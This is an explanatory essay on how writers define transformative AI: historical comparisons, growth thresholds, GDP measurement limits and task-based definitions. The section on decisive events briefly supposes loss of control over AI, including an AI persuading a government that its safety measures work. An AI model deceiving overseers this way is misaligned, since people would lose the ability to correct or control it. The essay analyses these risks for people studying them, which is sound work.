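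Growth accounting measures how much steam contributed to growth, but it doesn't show how much slower growth would have been without steam, since mill owners might have invested in something else. It also leaves out benefits that spread beyond the users of steam engines. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power. They were probably larger afterwards, when better engines helped factories cluster in cities and steamships made trade cheaper.

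Even at its peak, steam added less to annual growth than computers and telecommunications did in the United States between 1974 and 1990, when they contributed 0.68 percentage points a year. Crafts attributes a little under 0.2 points of that to how American statisticians measure computer prices, but the remainder still exceeds steam's peak contribution.

### What "comparable" could mean

If "comparable to the Industrial Revolution" refers to Britain's first fifty years of industrialization, the threshold is low. British output per worker rose by 16% from all causes between 1770 and 1820. Even Cowen's extra half point of annual growth would make the economy about 28% larger after fifty years than it would otherwise have been. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but on this reading someone who expects far less from AI than its enthusiasts do could still call it transformative.

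The threshold would also change whenever historians revised their estimates. In 1962 the standard estimate was that output per worker grew 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830, or 47% in total. The figure Crafts now uses implies total growth of less than 10%.

If the phrase refers to the eventual change in living standards, the bar is very high. World income per head would have to rise about 33 times over, and that still isn't a complete definition, because slow growth gets there in the end. At 2% a year, income per head multiplies by 33 in

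ln 33 / ln 1.02 ≈ 177 years,

with no help from AI. This reading therefore needs a time limit, which authors who convert the comparison into a growth rate build in. Some of Muehlhauser's measures have natural ceilings as well. The share of people living in democracies cannot exceed 100% and the share in extreme poverty cannot fall below zero, so AI could not repeat the whole improvement since 1800 on either measure. Open Philanthropy clearly has the eventual change in mind, although it thinks developments may lock in such a change decades before most of it happens.

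A change this large could also be for the worse. Muehlhauser found no such case in recorded history, so he guessed what a "reverse industrial revolution" would take. The First World War and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed about 4% of the world's population without stopping the improvement in living standards. He would start to worry seriously about a catastrophe that killed 15% within three decades, though he admits this figure is somewhat arbitrary. A worldwide authoritarian government might have a comparable effect with far fewer deaths.

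Crafts's own account of the period suggests a third meaning. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention" rather than fast short-run growth. Inventors learned to investigate systematically what worked and to share the results, so progress continued when it might otherwise have faded. On this reading, AI would be comparable if it permanently changed how people make discoveries, even if growth stayed low for decades. This meaning fits Karnofsky's wish to include AI that can do research and little else. But nobody in 1800 could have known that the inventions would keep coming, and it would be just as hard to tell early on whether AI had permanently changed research or only led to a decade of good results.

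Writers also disagree about what the Industrial Revolution includes. Crawford (2022), writing for the website Roots of Progress, argues that accounts centred on steam and coal are too narrow, and that the period was part of broader and longer trends. A wider definition makes it harder for any single technology to be comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

### What the agricultural revolution adds

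Karnofsky's definition also covers a transition comparable to the agricultural revolution, when hunter-gatherers began to farm and settle in large societies. Muehlhauser considers it the best rival to the Industrial Revolution in size. He leaves it out of his chart because it predates written records and the data on well-being are poor.

Surviving evidence suggests farming may have made people's lives worse. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky guesses that quality of life declined noticeably with the rise of agriculture, from about 10,000 BCE, and that more people came to live under strict hierarchies or in slavery. He says he could easily change his mind, for example if he became more confident in the very low estimates of life expectancy before farming. Average income may not have improved much. The economist Robert Lucas, whom Muehlhauser quotes, writes that production and population grew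 at roughly the same rate from the earliest historical times until about 1800, so extra output fed more people without making the average person richer.

Using farming as a yardstick therefore broadens the definition considerably. An AI that reorganised how everyone lived but left most people no richer or healthier might be comparable to the agricultural revolution, though it would fall far short of the industrial one on Muehlhauser's measures. Farming also took thousands of years to spread, so it doesn't help decide how fast a transition has to be to count as transformative.

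### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone replace the single comparison with three levels of change. They distinguish the breadth of a change (how many aspects of life it affects) from its extremity (how large it is for its time). At every level, the change must be "practically irreversible".

| Level | What has to change | Past example | AI that might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
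| Narrowly transformative | One domain or sector, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Widespread surveillance; drone swarms |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity; the internal combustion engine | Practical language interfaces; systems that learn from stored data to make decisions |
| Radically transformative | As above, and by enough to change measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions, with domesticated plants and steam power as early drivers | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks |

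A system belongs to a level if it could cause that kind of change. People can therefore classify AI in advance, but they can also disagree about the classification as long as they disagree about the future. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not claim that AI must pass through the levels in order. Nuclear weapons never led directly to anything broader, and AI might reach the highest level without a smaller transformation first as a warning.

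Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, separates the upper two levels in much the same way. He thinks AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology and could also become a "revolutionary" one. He reserves that word for general-purpose technologies that change the basic nature of production, such as domesticated crops and the steam engine.

Crafts's figures make steam an awkward example of the highest level. Steam contributed almost nothing to measured growth before 1830, so it is hard to see it as the early driver of the Industrial Revolution. It also added less to annual productivity growth than computers did, although Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would place computers at the middle level and treat a widespread rise in productivity as a main sign of that level. Steam seems to rank higher because of everything else that happened in the same period. Gruetzemacher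 and Whittlestone partly accept this, since they doubt that any single technology caused the Industrial Revolution. They suggest that AI could still reach the highest level because it is a method that produces a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotics.

The scheme also works best when breadth and extremity rise together, as they do in the examples Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone deliberately chose. A change can be extreme within one domain, as nuclear weapons were for war between great powers, and still rank below electricity. The same problem arises with AI surveillance, which is placed at the lowest level because it mainly affects policing, privacy and the power of the state. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that its effects could be much wider if it made authoritarian rule robust.

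### Does irreversibility separate large changes from small ones?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone follow earlier work in calling a change irreversible if its effects last a long time, undoing it is impossible or extremely costly, and it creates, destroys or damages something that has no functional equivalent. They add "practically" because nobody can be sure that a change is irreversible in theory. A change is practically irreversible if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it.

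Nuclear weapons pass because the knowledge of how to build them would survive even if governments dismantled their warheads, and great powers have to plan their conflicts around it. Electricity passes because people depend on it. A country could in principle shut down its power stations, but the damage to health care and trade would probably kill a great many people.

The QWERTY keyboard is harder to classify. Its inventor patented it for typewriters in 1878, and it has been the most common layout ever since, although many people now think a different one would be better. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone present it as a case of lock-in, in which a technology becomes so widely used that switching to another is extremely difficult. It has lasted, and replacing it everywhere would be expensive. But another layout would do the same job, so it is hard to name anything irreplaceable that QWERTY created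 or destroyed.

If the keyboard counts as an irreversible change, then an irreversible change can be trivial. If it doesn't, that is because substitutes exist, which has nothing to do with how much the keyboard changed people's lives. Either way, the keyboard differs from electricity in the breadth and extremity of the change.

Irreversibility is better at separating lasting changes from passing ones. The Black Death was one of the worst disasters in history, but Muehlhauser finds no lasting effect on world population. The deaths themselves were irreversible, so the Black Death counts as a passing change only if irreversibility is judged by long-run trends in human life, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge it. They also exclude racial and gender bias in AI systems, arguing that the past century's progress shows such problems are reversible to a significant degree. Under this criterion,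 a serious and widespread harm may not count as transformative at any level.

People can also be wrong about what is irreversible. AI could qualify as radically transformative by reversing a trend that people had thought irreversible. A long decline in life expectancy around the world might be an example. An earlier change that had seemed to meet the test of irreversibility would then turn out not to have met it.

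### Significant, irreversible and society-wide

In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, defined TAI as "AI that causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". The group drew on a 2023 survey of terms by Matthijs Maas. By its summary, Maas found that definitions of advanced AI concern a system's form and architecture, how it might come about, its general effects on society, or its critical capabilities. He identified two themes in descriptions of TAI: significant and irreversible change across all of society, and a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Convergence Analysis took its definition almost word for word from the first theme and kept the two revolutions as "loose benchmarks".

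Because the changes must affect all of society, the definition excludes narrowly transformative AI. An AI that permanently changed warfare but left schools, hospitals and offices much as they were would not qualify. The definition covers both higher levels, and its wording closely resembles that of the middle one, which the group quotes as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition of TAI. However, "causes" is stricter than their "potential" because, read literally, it excludes a system that could transform society but has not yet done so.

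Most of the group's examples involve much larger changes than electricity brought. In one, a narrow AI system revolutionises energy production and ends scarcity and poverty. In another, a totalitarian state uses AI to defeat its rivals and establish an extremely stable regime. In a third, someone uses AI to create a virus that kills nearly all humans. All three would plausibly be radically transformative.

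In the remaining example, AI automates a large fraction of current tasks, which leads to mass unemployment and possibly economic chaos. This outcome is less clearly irreversible. Handloom weaving never recovered from the power loom, but new occupations appeared elsewhere. Lower-middle-class families, many of whom did this new work, rose from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. Automation may be permanent even if the unemployment it causes is not, and the definition doesn't specify which of the two has to last.

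"Significant" also doesn't specify how large the change must be. Electricity changed nearly every part of life, and nobody could now remove it, so an AI that changed the world as much as electricity did would probably satisfy the group's one-sentence definition, but such an AI would fall well short of the group's benchmarks.

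## Thresholds set in economic growth

Ajeya Cotra turned Karnofsky's comparison with the Industrial Revolution into a number. In 2020, as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, she drafted *Forecasting Transformative AI From Biological Anchors*, a report on when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train a transformative model. She started from the growth figures that Metaculus also uses, in which the rise from about 0.1% a year to about 1% is a tenfold acceleration. For Cotra, transformative AI is software that causes another tenfold acceleration. The world economy now grows by 2% to 3% a year, so her threshold is

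10 × (2% to 3%) = 20% to 30% a year.

Even at 20% annual growth, world output more than doubles in four years. Cotra called this a very extreme standard and noted that most economists would not consider even 6% plausible this century. Her definition also assumes that people use the software wherever that would be profitable. The threshold therefore describes the growth AI could produce if fully used, which may differ from the growth statisticians record in the year the software appears.

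Cotra explained the definition's purpose to Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether the chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years was in the tens of per cent. If so, it would put more money into AI and could be more specific about which institutions and researchers mattered. A rough threshold was good enough for that decision. Her estimates of the computation needed to train a transformative model spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, so the difference between 20% and 30% growth was a minor uncertainty by comparison.

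### Multiply or add

The same history supports a much lower threshold. Growth rose by 0.9 percentage points, from 0.1% to 1%. Adding that to today's 2% to 3% gives roughly 3% to 4%, about a seventh of Cotra's figure.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which Tom Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy, set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year and estimated the chance that the world economy would reach it by 2100. Davidson argued in part that growth had already risen from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise had a precedent. In his review, Benjamin Jones, one of the economists behind the model of invention that Clancy used, argues for measuring such a rise in percentage points added rather than as a multiple.

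Jones objects that the ratio depends on the growth rate of the distant past, which nobody knows well. If that rate was 0.1%, growth has since risen thirtyfold, and the same reasoning would make 90% growth plausible. If it was 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold, which gives a precedent for 300%. If it was zero, the ratio is infinite. The difference between the past and present rates is about 3 percentage points in every case, and adding that to today's rate gives about 6%.

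Davidson concedes that the ratio is sensitive and says he now relies on it less. But he imagines two economists in 1600, after growth had risen from 0.03% to 0.3%. One reasons by ratios and refuses to rule out 3%. The other says that growth has only ever risen by about 0.3 percentage points, and that an economy doubling every 25 years is absurd. The first turned out to be right. Davidson also suggests counting only growth rates that societies sustained for several consecutive doublings of output, which stops anyone from choosing an arbitrarily low starting point. At 0.03% a year, a single doubling takes about 2,300 years.

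The example from 1600 shows that adding can fail badly, but it is one case, and Davidson chose it knowing the outcome. Another weakness of adding is that the result depends on the date chosen for the end of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's figures stop at 1% and give a threshold of 3% to 4%, while Jones's run to the present and give 6%.

The lower additive threshold has a more serious problem as a definition. American output per hour grew by more than 3% a year from the Second World War until the early 1970s, according to Brookings' *Machines of mind*, but few people would call those decades a second Industrial Revolution. A threshold of 3% or 4% would mostly pick out decades of strong growth, at least if applied to a single rich country. This threshold is close to Ramani and Wang's, though theirs excludes growth from a larger population.

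The choice between multiplying and adding also changes how to classify forecasts from economists who don't expect explosive growth. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists one from Goldman Sachs in which AI adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth and one from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in which it adds 2.8. Both exceed the 0.9 points that the Industrial Revolution added according to Cotra's figures, but neither would bring growth anywhere near 20%.

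### What 30% a year would mean

Jones finds 30% growth very unlikely, partly because of what it would entail. By his rounding, income per head would grow a thousandfold in 25 years. American income per head today is about 100 times the level at which people starve, so he concludes that the world would have to make all the material progress in human history ten times over in those 25 years.

The phrase "ten times over" again measures progress by absolute differences. In proportional terms, a thousandfold gain is only one and a half times the hundredfold gain achieved over history, measured on a logarithmic scale. That would still be an astonishing amount of progress in 25 years.

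Davidson answers that a very large rise in output could happen without unheard-of technology. Average world output per head is about $10,000 a year, and some people already consume more than $1 million a year. Raising everyone to that level would multiply output by 100, which takes about 18 years at 30% annual growth. He thinks this would need little new infrastructure, but that is hard to accept because some of what rich people buy is scarce by nature. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford and Epoch AI, lists natural beaches and cleared flight paths for private jets among the goods that may stay in fixed supply in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026).

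At such rates, the method of compounding matters. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research institute that studies the future of AI, Trammell calculated that 25 years of 30% growth would make the economy about 700 times larger if compounded once a year, and about 1,800 times larger if compounded continuously. At 2%, the two methods give almost the same answer, so economists rarely have to specify one.

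### Other growth thresholds

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a threshold in total factor productivity (TFP). As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports the definition, transformative AI raises TFP growth by at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. It might do so by making radically new products or production processes possible, or by changing which inputs are scarce.

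Comparing this with the other thresholds means converting it into output growth, which takes several assumptions. Suppose TFP has historically grown by 1% a year, "3 to 5 times" means a new rate of 3% to 5%, hours worked grow by 0.5% a year, and capital earns a third of all income. Suppose also that firms keep investing until capital grows as fast as output. If g is output growth and a is TFP growth, then

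g = a + g/3 + (2/3 × 0.5%), so g = 1.5a + 0.5%.

With TFP growth of 1%, the formula gives output growth of 2%, which is ordinary for a rich country. TFP growth of 3% gives 5%, and TFP growth of 5% gives 8%. If investment did not speed up, output would grow by only 4% to 6%.

Two of these assumptions, the historical average and capital's share of income, matter a great deal. If the historical average were 0.5%, tripling it would mean TFP growth of 1.5%, and on the same assumptions post-war America was already growing faster than that. Automation might raise capital's share by moving work from people to machines. If capital earned 90% of income, TFP growth of 3% would eventually produce output growth of about 30%. The economists' threshold and Cotra's are far apart in today's economy, but they could therefore coincide in one run almost entirely by machines.

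Brynjolfsson and his co-authors sometimes define transformative AI by ability instead of growth. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes a conference they held in September 2025. They told contributors to assume that a "country of geniuses in a data center" exists and to work out the consequences. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and means millions of systems at least as good as the world's brightest people in nearly every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human. A definition based on ability suits that exercise better than one based on growth, which would have assumed part of the answer.

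The 10% growth test in METR's list of AGI definitions comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. METR cites a February 2025 press report in which he said that true AGI means growth at that rate. The $100 billion profit test in the same list comes from a reported agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI and is far easier to pass. World output exceeds $100 trillion a year, so profits of that size would be less than 0.1% of it.

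The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses growth to describe how abruptly advanced AI arrives. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* summarises his test, under which take-off is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it begins its first doubling within one year. A four-year doubling takes growth of about 19% a year. Christiano calls that slow only in comparison with an economy that doubles every year, which is an example of the singularity reference point. If growth jumped from 3% to 300% a year without a four-year doubling in between, take-off would be fast.

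Some forecasters date the arrival of advanced AI to the first year in which world output doubles. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, mentions these forecasters in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's version of his essay. He considers Cotra's threshold much better than theirs.

| Threshold | Output growth per year | Doubling time | Region and baseline | How long it must last | Purpose |
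|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution, by adding (Cotra's history) | 3–4% | 23–18 years | World; today's 2–3% plus 0.9 points | No period | Alternative reading of the same history |
| Industrial Revolution, by adding (Jones's history) | About 6% | 12 years | Leading economies; today's 3% plus 3 points | No period | Criticism of Davidson's ratio |
| TFP at 3–5 times its average (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 5–8%, on the assumptions above | 14–9 years | Depends on whose average, and from when | No period | Research agenda for economists |
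| Nadella | 10% | 7.3 years | World; no baseline | No period | Test of AGI |
| Christiano | 19%, then 100% | 4 years, then 1 | World; no baseline | One full doubling at each pace | Distinguishing slow from fast take-off |
| Cotra | 20–30% | 3.8–2.6 years | World; ten times today's 2–3% | No period, but output doubles within four years | Forecasts for a funder |
| Davidson | 30% | 2.6 years | World; ten times today's 3% | No period; reached by 2100 | Estimating the chance of explosive growth |
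| First one-year doubling | 100% | 1 year | World; no baseline | One year | Dating the arrival of advanced AI |

Most of these thresholds leave out how long the growth has to last. One year at 30% makes the world 30% richer, while ten years make it almost 14 times richer. Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth includes a ten-year period, and Christiano's test includes a period by construction. The others would need one before anyone could use them to settle a bet.

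The region a threshold covers matters because a poor country can grow quickly by adopting technology that richer countries already have. World output is harder to raise this way, but Davidson's example of universal luxury shows that even a hundredfold rise could come largely from spreading things that some people already own. A threshold for the leading economies would better isolate the effect of new technology, but it would exclude an AI that made every poor country rich, which most people would surely call transformative.

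Some scenarios described as extreme still fall short of the higher thresholds. In the "extreme change" case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. If that gain built up over four years on top of 2% growth, the economy would grow by a little over 9% a year. That rate exceeds the TFP threshold on the assumptions above and is close to Nadella's, but it is less than half of Cotra's lower figure.

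### Decisive events before growth

Kokotajlo thinks economic output is the wrong measure for people worried about losing control of AI. He cares about the point of no return, after which people can do little to change how advanced AI turns out. Improving AI would bring about both this point and faster growth, but different abilities might cause them, and each would follow after its own delay. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar.

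He gives several ways people could lose control before economic growth speeds up. New abilities tend to appear in very expensive systems. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run could not replace ordinary office workers, but might be well worth the price to a political faction that wanted a brilliant strategist. Rival superpowers might keep their best systems off the market, so AI that could speed up the world economy would exist without doing so. An AI might also only need to persuade a government that its safety measures work, which could take much less time than building factories.

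Kokotajlo also draws on colonial history. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output was still following its old trend and did not accelerate strongly until about 1850. The parallel with AI is loose, as Kokotajlo admits, but this history shows that control of much of the world can change without a strong acceleration in economic growth.

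One objection is that there are many more ways to be useful than to seize control, so growth should pick up first. Kokotajlo replies that a visible acceleration requires AI to take over an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that by then it might also be able to do what one of the dangerous routes requires. He does not claim that control would certainly be lost before growth rises. If that is plausible, someone mainly concerned about control cannot rely on a growth threshold for warning. The argument is much weaker for someone who wants to know when AI will make people richer.

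### What national accounts leave out

Output may also fail to show economic changes that have already happened. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect official statistics to show a transformation only after long delays, because statisticians must first revise their categories, surveys and even concepts.

Free services are the simplest case of value that national accounts miss. In May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so fewer than one user in 25 was paying for it. National accounts record household spending, so they show no spending by the other users. Economists call the value people get beyond what they pay consumer surplus. Cunningham's table of forecasts has a separate column for consumer surplus, which is marked "not discussed" for Goldman Sachs.

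AI that firms use in production is even harder to trace. Official tables show how much each industry buys from the others, but they usually group AI with other software, and many AI features come inside products that firms already bought. British surveys in 2023 and 2024 found about a fifth of firms using or testing AI. Such surveys generally record whether a firm uses AI, not how much, so a company that tried a chatbot once can count the same as one that rebuilt its business around AI.

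Coyle and Poquiz compare this with steam power. If statisticians had kept such tables during the Industrial Revolution, they would have recorded more steam engines going into the cotton industry and more cotton coming out. But they would have missed the factory system unless they had also counted factories and textile workers in towns.

Real growth is also hard to measure because statisticians have to remove the effect of price changes, which means judging how much of a price reflects better quality. AI services can improve greatly while their price stays the same, and an adjustment that misses the improvement will understate growth. Firms can also use AI to make advertisements, designs and software that last for years. Accountants would normally value these as investments, at their cost or market price, but the cost may be close to zero and there may be no comparable sales.

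These problems affect the TFP threshold too, because economists calculate TFP from real GDP. Brynjolfsson, who helped propose that threshold, has worked on an alternative to GDP called GDP-B, which uses surveys of how much money people would want for giving up products such as free software.

### New goods and the growth rate

Better surveys would not solve the problem that most concerns Trammell. Leaving aside investment, government spending and trade, real GDP growth is an average of how fast the quantity of each good grows, weighted by its share of spending:

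g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

A good that takes 20% of spending adds 0.2 points to growth when its quantity rises by 1%. Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend more and more of their money on music. Once they spend half on each, measured growth is

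0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1% = 3%,

and in the long run it falls towards 1%. People have all the food they would have had anyway, and they have music as well. They are better off, and growth is lower because of it.

If the quartets then disappear, real GDP falls again. People now have exactly what they would have had if nobody had ever invented the quartet, yet measured GDP is lower. Measured GDP therefore depends on the order of events as well as on what people end up with. The order stops mattering only if everyone has the same tastes and divides spending in the same proportions at every income. Those conditions don't hold, since a starving person spends a much larger share on food than a billionaire does.

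GDP is still useful for ordinary comparisons. A country with a high GDP is nearly always a better place to live than one with a low GDP, and the same is usually true of one country in different decades. Trammell's claim is about comparing possible futures. AI may speed up the invention of new goods as well as the production of old ones, and new goods tend to start out scarce and expensive. Copies of *The Canterbury Tales* are already free and unlimited, for example, but readers now spend their money on new books. In one of Trammell's models, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but measured growth never changes because spending keeps moving to goods that are still scarce.

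In the extreme case, this means that machines could do all human work and technology could advance explosively without growth passing Cotra's threshold. Trammell's central guess is instead that a fully automated economy would grow millions of times faster than today's, because robots that build robots could multiply very quickly. But he gives about a one in four chance that its measured growth would never exceed ten times the current rate.

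The string quartet example is deliberately artificial, and Trammell does not claim to know what people will want when they are hundreds of times richer, so the size of the effect is unknown. But defining transformative AI by GDP growth could exclude a fully automated world, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the term.

### Why growth remains attractive

People who use growth thresholds can reply that every measure is imperfect and that GDP is public. Statistical offices publish it for nearly every country under broadly common rules. Economists have also estimated it for earlier centuries, and Cotra's calculation depends on those estimates. GDP growth is also hard to fake, whereas an AI company can simply announce that it has built AGI and may have commercial reasons to do so.

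Kokotajlo prefers a vague definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong one. He hopes for better proxies than GDP, and thinks the market value of leading AI companies would be significantly better. Share prices react faster than output because investors pay for expected profits. But they also rise in bubbles, and competition can hold down the profits of companies whose products change the world.

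Measurement errors weaken the reply more when the threshold is lower. *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics*, an August 2026 report from Epoch AI, finds that official figures have understated American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they omit most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028. A 2-point error would hardly matter to someone checking for growth of 30%, but it is more than twice the 0.9 points that separate ordinary growth from the lowest threshold in the table. At that threshold, a dispute about accounting could decide whether AI counts as transformative.

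High growth is also much better evidence that a transformation has happened than low growth is that it hasn't. If the world economy grew by 30% a year for a decade, something enormous would have happened, and Kokotajlo himself doubts that anything except AI could cause such an acceleration in the next twenty years. Even Trammell tentatively accepts GDP growth as a measure of how fast the world feels as if it is changing. But growth of 2% is compatible with AI that does little, with AI whose benefits go unmeasured, and with AI that has already taken control of decisions from humans.

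Other economic statistics might give earlier warning. The economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for signs of an approaching singularity, such as a steady rise in the share of income that goes to owners of capital. Trammell told Epoch AI that this can give little advance warning, since the share may not move until automation is well under way. He suggests tracing spending on a product back through its whole supply chain to see how much goes to owners and how much to workers. For semiconductors, the split has stayed about even. If nearly all the money began going to owners, chip production would be close to running without people, possibly well before the rest of the economy showed any change.

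## Thresholds set in tasks, jobs and research

Growth figures show a transformation only after it has begun, but developers can test an AI system as soon as they have built it. Many authors therefore define transformative AI by an ability they expect to cause the transformation. A government could test an AI system on the work of an accountant or a chemist and act on the result long before GDP changed.

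Using such a test means assuming that an AI with the ability would have the effect, and that no AI without the ability would. If the first assumption is wrong, an AI could pass the test without causing a transformation, and if the second is wrong, an AI could cause one without passing. Karnofsky accepted both risks in 2016, when he added a longer list of qualifying systems to his short definition. He thought that anything on the list would quite likely satisfy the short definition, but he noted that neither strictly implies the other.

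The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI* classes TAI as a term about effects, but two of the three descriptions in the list it quotes begin with the words "AI systems capable of".

### Karnofsky's longer list

An AI counts as transformative if it fits at least one description on Karnofsky's list. One description covers systems that could, without human help, do all the work required of human scientists in developing another technology. That technology must eventually get most of the credit for a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky required the ability to work alone to exclude the research software of 2016, but the AI doesn't have to actually work alone, since scientists and AI might make faster progress together.

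This test partly settles how to credit AI for a change it only helped to cause. If cheap fusion power transformed the world, an AI that could have designed the reactor by itself would count as transformative, but one that only helped the engineers would not. Nobody could apply the test when the AI was new, though, because the result depends on what people later say about fusion.

Another description covers technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, if it becomes the main driver of a comparable transition. It sets no minimum level of ability, so a fairly simple system that made a dictatorship permanent might qualify. A system that governments never used would not qualify, however capable it was.

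The remaining description is the only one people could test in advance. It covers AI able to do the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, more than half of the world's wages, or both. The AI must work unaided and cost about as much as the people it could replace. Karnofsky expected an AI this broad to be far better than people at some things, and so to fit one of the other descriptions too.

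### Why the year matters

Fixing the list at the jobs of 2016 changes the test, because people change jobs when machines take over their work. If AI took over bookkeeping and the bookkeepers became carers, a test based on current jobs would drop bookkeeping and give more weight to care. AI could take over one occupation after another without ever reaching half of current jobs, because people would keep moving to work that machines could not do. With the list fixed at 2016, bookkeeping still counts, and AI's share rises with each occupation it takes over.

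Farming shows how far the two tests can drift apart. Agriculture accounted for most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies and is now only 1% to 2% of American GDP, according to Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*. Measured against the jobs of 1700, machines have already taken over an enormous share of human work. Measured against today's jobs, the same machines hardly register. (A tractor with a driver would fail Karnofsky's test anyway, because it does not work unaided.)

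With a fixed year, AI could pass the test while nearly everyone still had a job, because people might have moved into higher-paid occupations that barely existed in 2016. The test is therefore poor for someone worried about unemployment, but reasonable for someone asking how much of the old economy machines could run. The list also becomes harder to use as it ages, because testers would have to reconstruct how people around the world worked in 2016. O*NET, a database of job tasks that researchers often use, covers only occupations in the United States.

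### Research without the rest of the economy

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky later focused on research and coined the name PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement") for AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be one system or many. For example, some AIs might write papers, others design experiments or factories, and others check the results, while "manager" AIs divide up the work. Like some of the systems he had in mind in 2016, PASTA could be narrower than AGI.

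The definition of PASTA no longer requires attributing changes in the world to a particular technology, so people could in principle recognise PASTA before the world changed. But the definition does not specify how much faster research must become. Scientists might automate their work gradually over decades, with each step only just offsetting the growing difficulty of new discoveries. Karnofsky expects a much more dramatic change, with world economic growth possibly reaching 100% a year or more. His forecast also depends on a theory of what automated research would do, which people can reject while accepting his definition.

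### Work that people can do from home

Cotra's growth threshold doesn't specify what the software would do. She told Filan that when she and her colleagues discussed strategy, they pictured something more specific, such as a single deep-learning model, or a group of models with similar designs, that automated enough tasks to speed up growth that much. One of her examples is a "virtual professional", which could do roughly any paid work that an educated person can do remotely with a computer and an internet connection.

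*AI Timelines*, a written debate by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, uses a similar but numerical threshold, the point when AI would be able to replace 99% of "current fully remote jobs", meaning those of 2023. Cotra, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil forecast when this would happen, a question taken from Cotra's slides. The host considered the question far from perfect as a measure of AI risk, but guessed that it would bring out most of the differences between the three forecasters.

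The 99% threshold allows for a few unusual jobs that resist automation, but it is still demanding. One reader, commenting on *AI Timelines*, gave the example of software projects that take a skilled person a week. These projects might make up less than 1% of remote work, but jobs at least as hard surely make up more than 1%, so an AI that could not do the projects would not meet the threshold.

### Geniuses, and then everyone

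Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center", which economists at the 2025 conference took as their starting point, requires much better performance than the virtual professional, which has to match an educated worker. Amodei's systems have to match the best minds in nearly every cognitive field and work many times faster. Neither definition requires the AI to have a physical body.

The conference papers show that the effects of this ability depend on much else. In one of them, as Agrawal and colleagues summarise it, firms at first make little use of their new geniuses. A genius is most useful for unusual problems, and managers have designed most work so that people can do it without solving any. The gains come after firms reorganise, and they depend on how many hard problems people want solved.

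*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives the most demanding definition. It defines TAI as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people, so that they could replace all human labour if deployed. The paper immediately follows this with Karnofsky's short definition, as though the two were equivalent. But Karnofsky's own list set the threshold at about half of jobs or wages, and it also included AI that could do little besides research.

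A formula in their paper shows what the stricter definition is meant to capture. H is human cognitive work, AI is the work of machines, and S is the combined result:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω).

The number β sets the weight of human work, and ω describes how well machines can replace people. If ω is negative, AI is a tool, and S falls to zero when people stop working. If ω is above zero, machines can keep S above zero without human work, and Growiec and his co-authors call this a world with TAI. Suppose β is one half and both inputs start at 1, so S is also 1. If AI then grows to 1,000 while human work stays the same, S rises to about 2 when ω is −1 and to about 500 when ω is 1.

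The same wording can define a different term. *What Will Remain for People to Do*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses AGI for machines that do all economically useful tasks more productively than people. Growiec and colleagues reserve AGI for AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, a lower threshold.

### How far the definitions can be ranked

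Ordered roughly from the narrowest ability to the broadest, the thresholds are AI that can do the research behind one revolutionary technology, PASTA, remote work, half of all jobs or wages, the country of geniuses, and full automation. Only the position of full automation is certain, because an AI that does every valuable task better than people can also do research, remote jobs and the jobs of 2016. Even that AI might be too expensive to meet Karnofsky's jobs threshold, since the definition of full automation used by Growiec and his co-authors does not mention cost.

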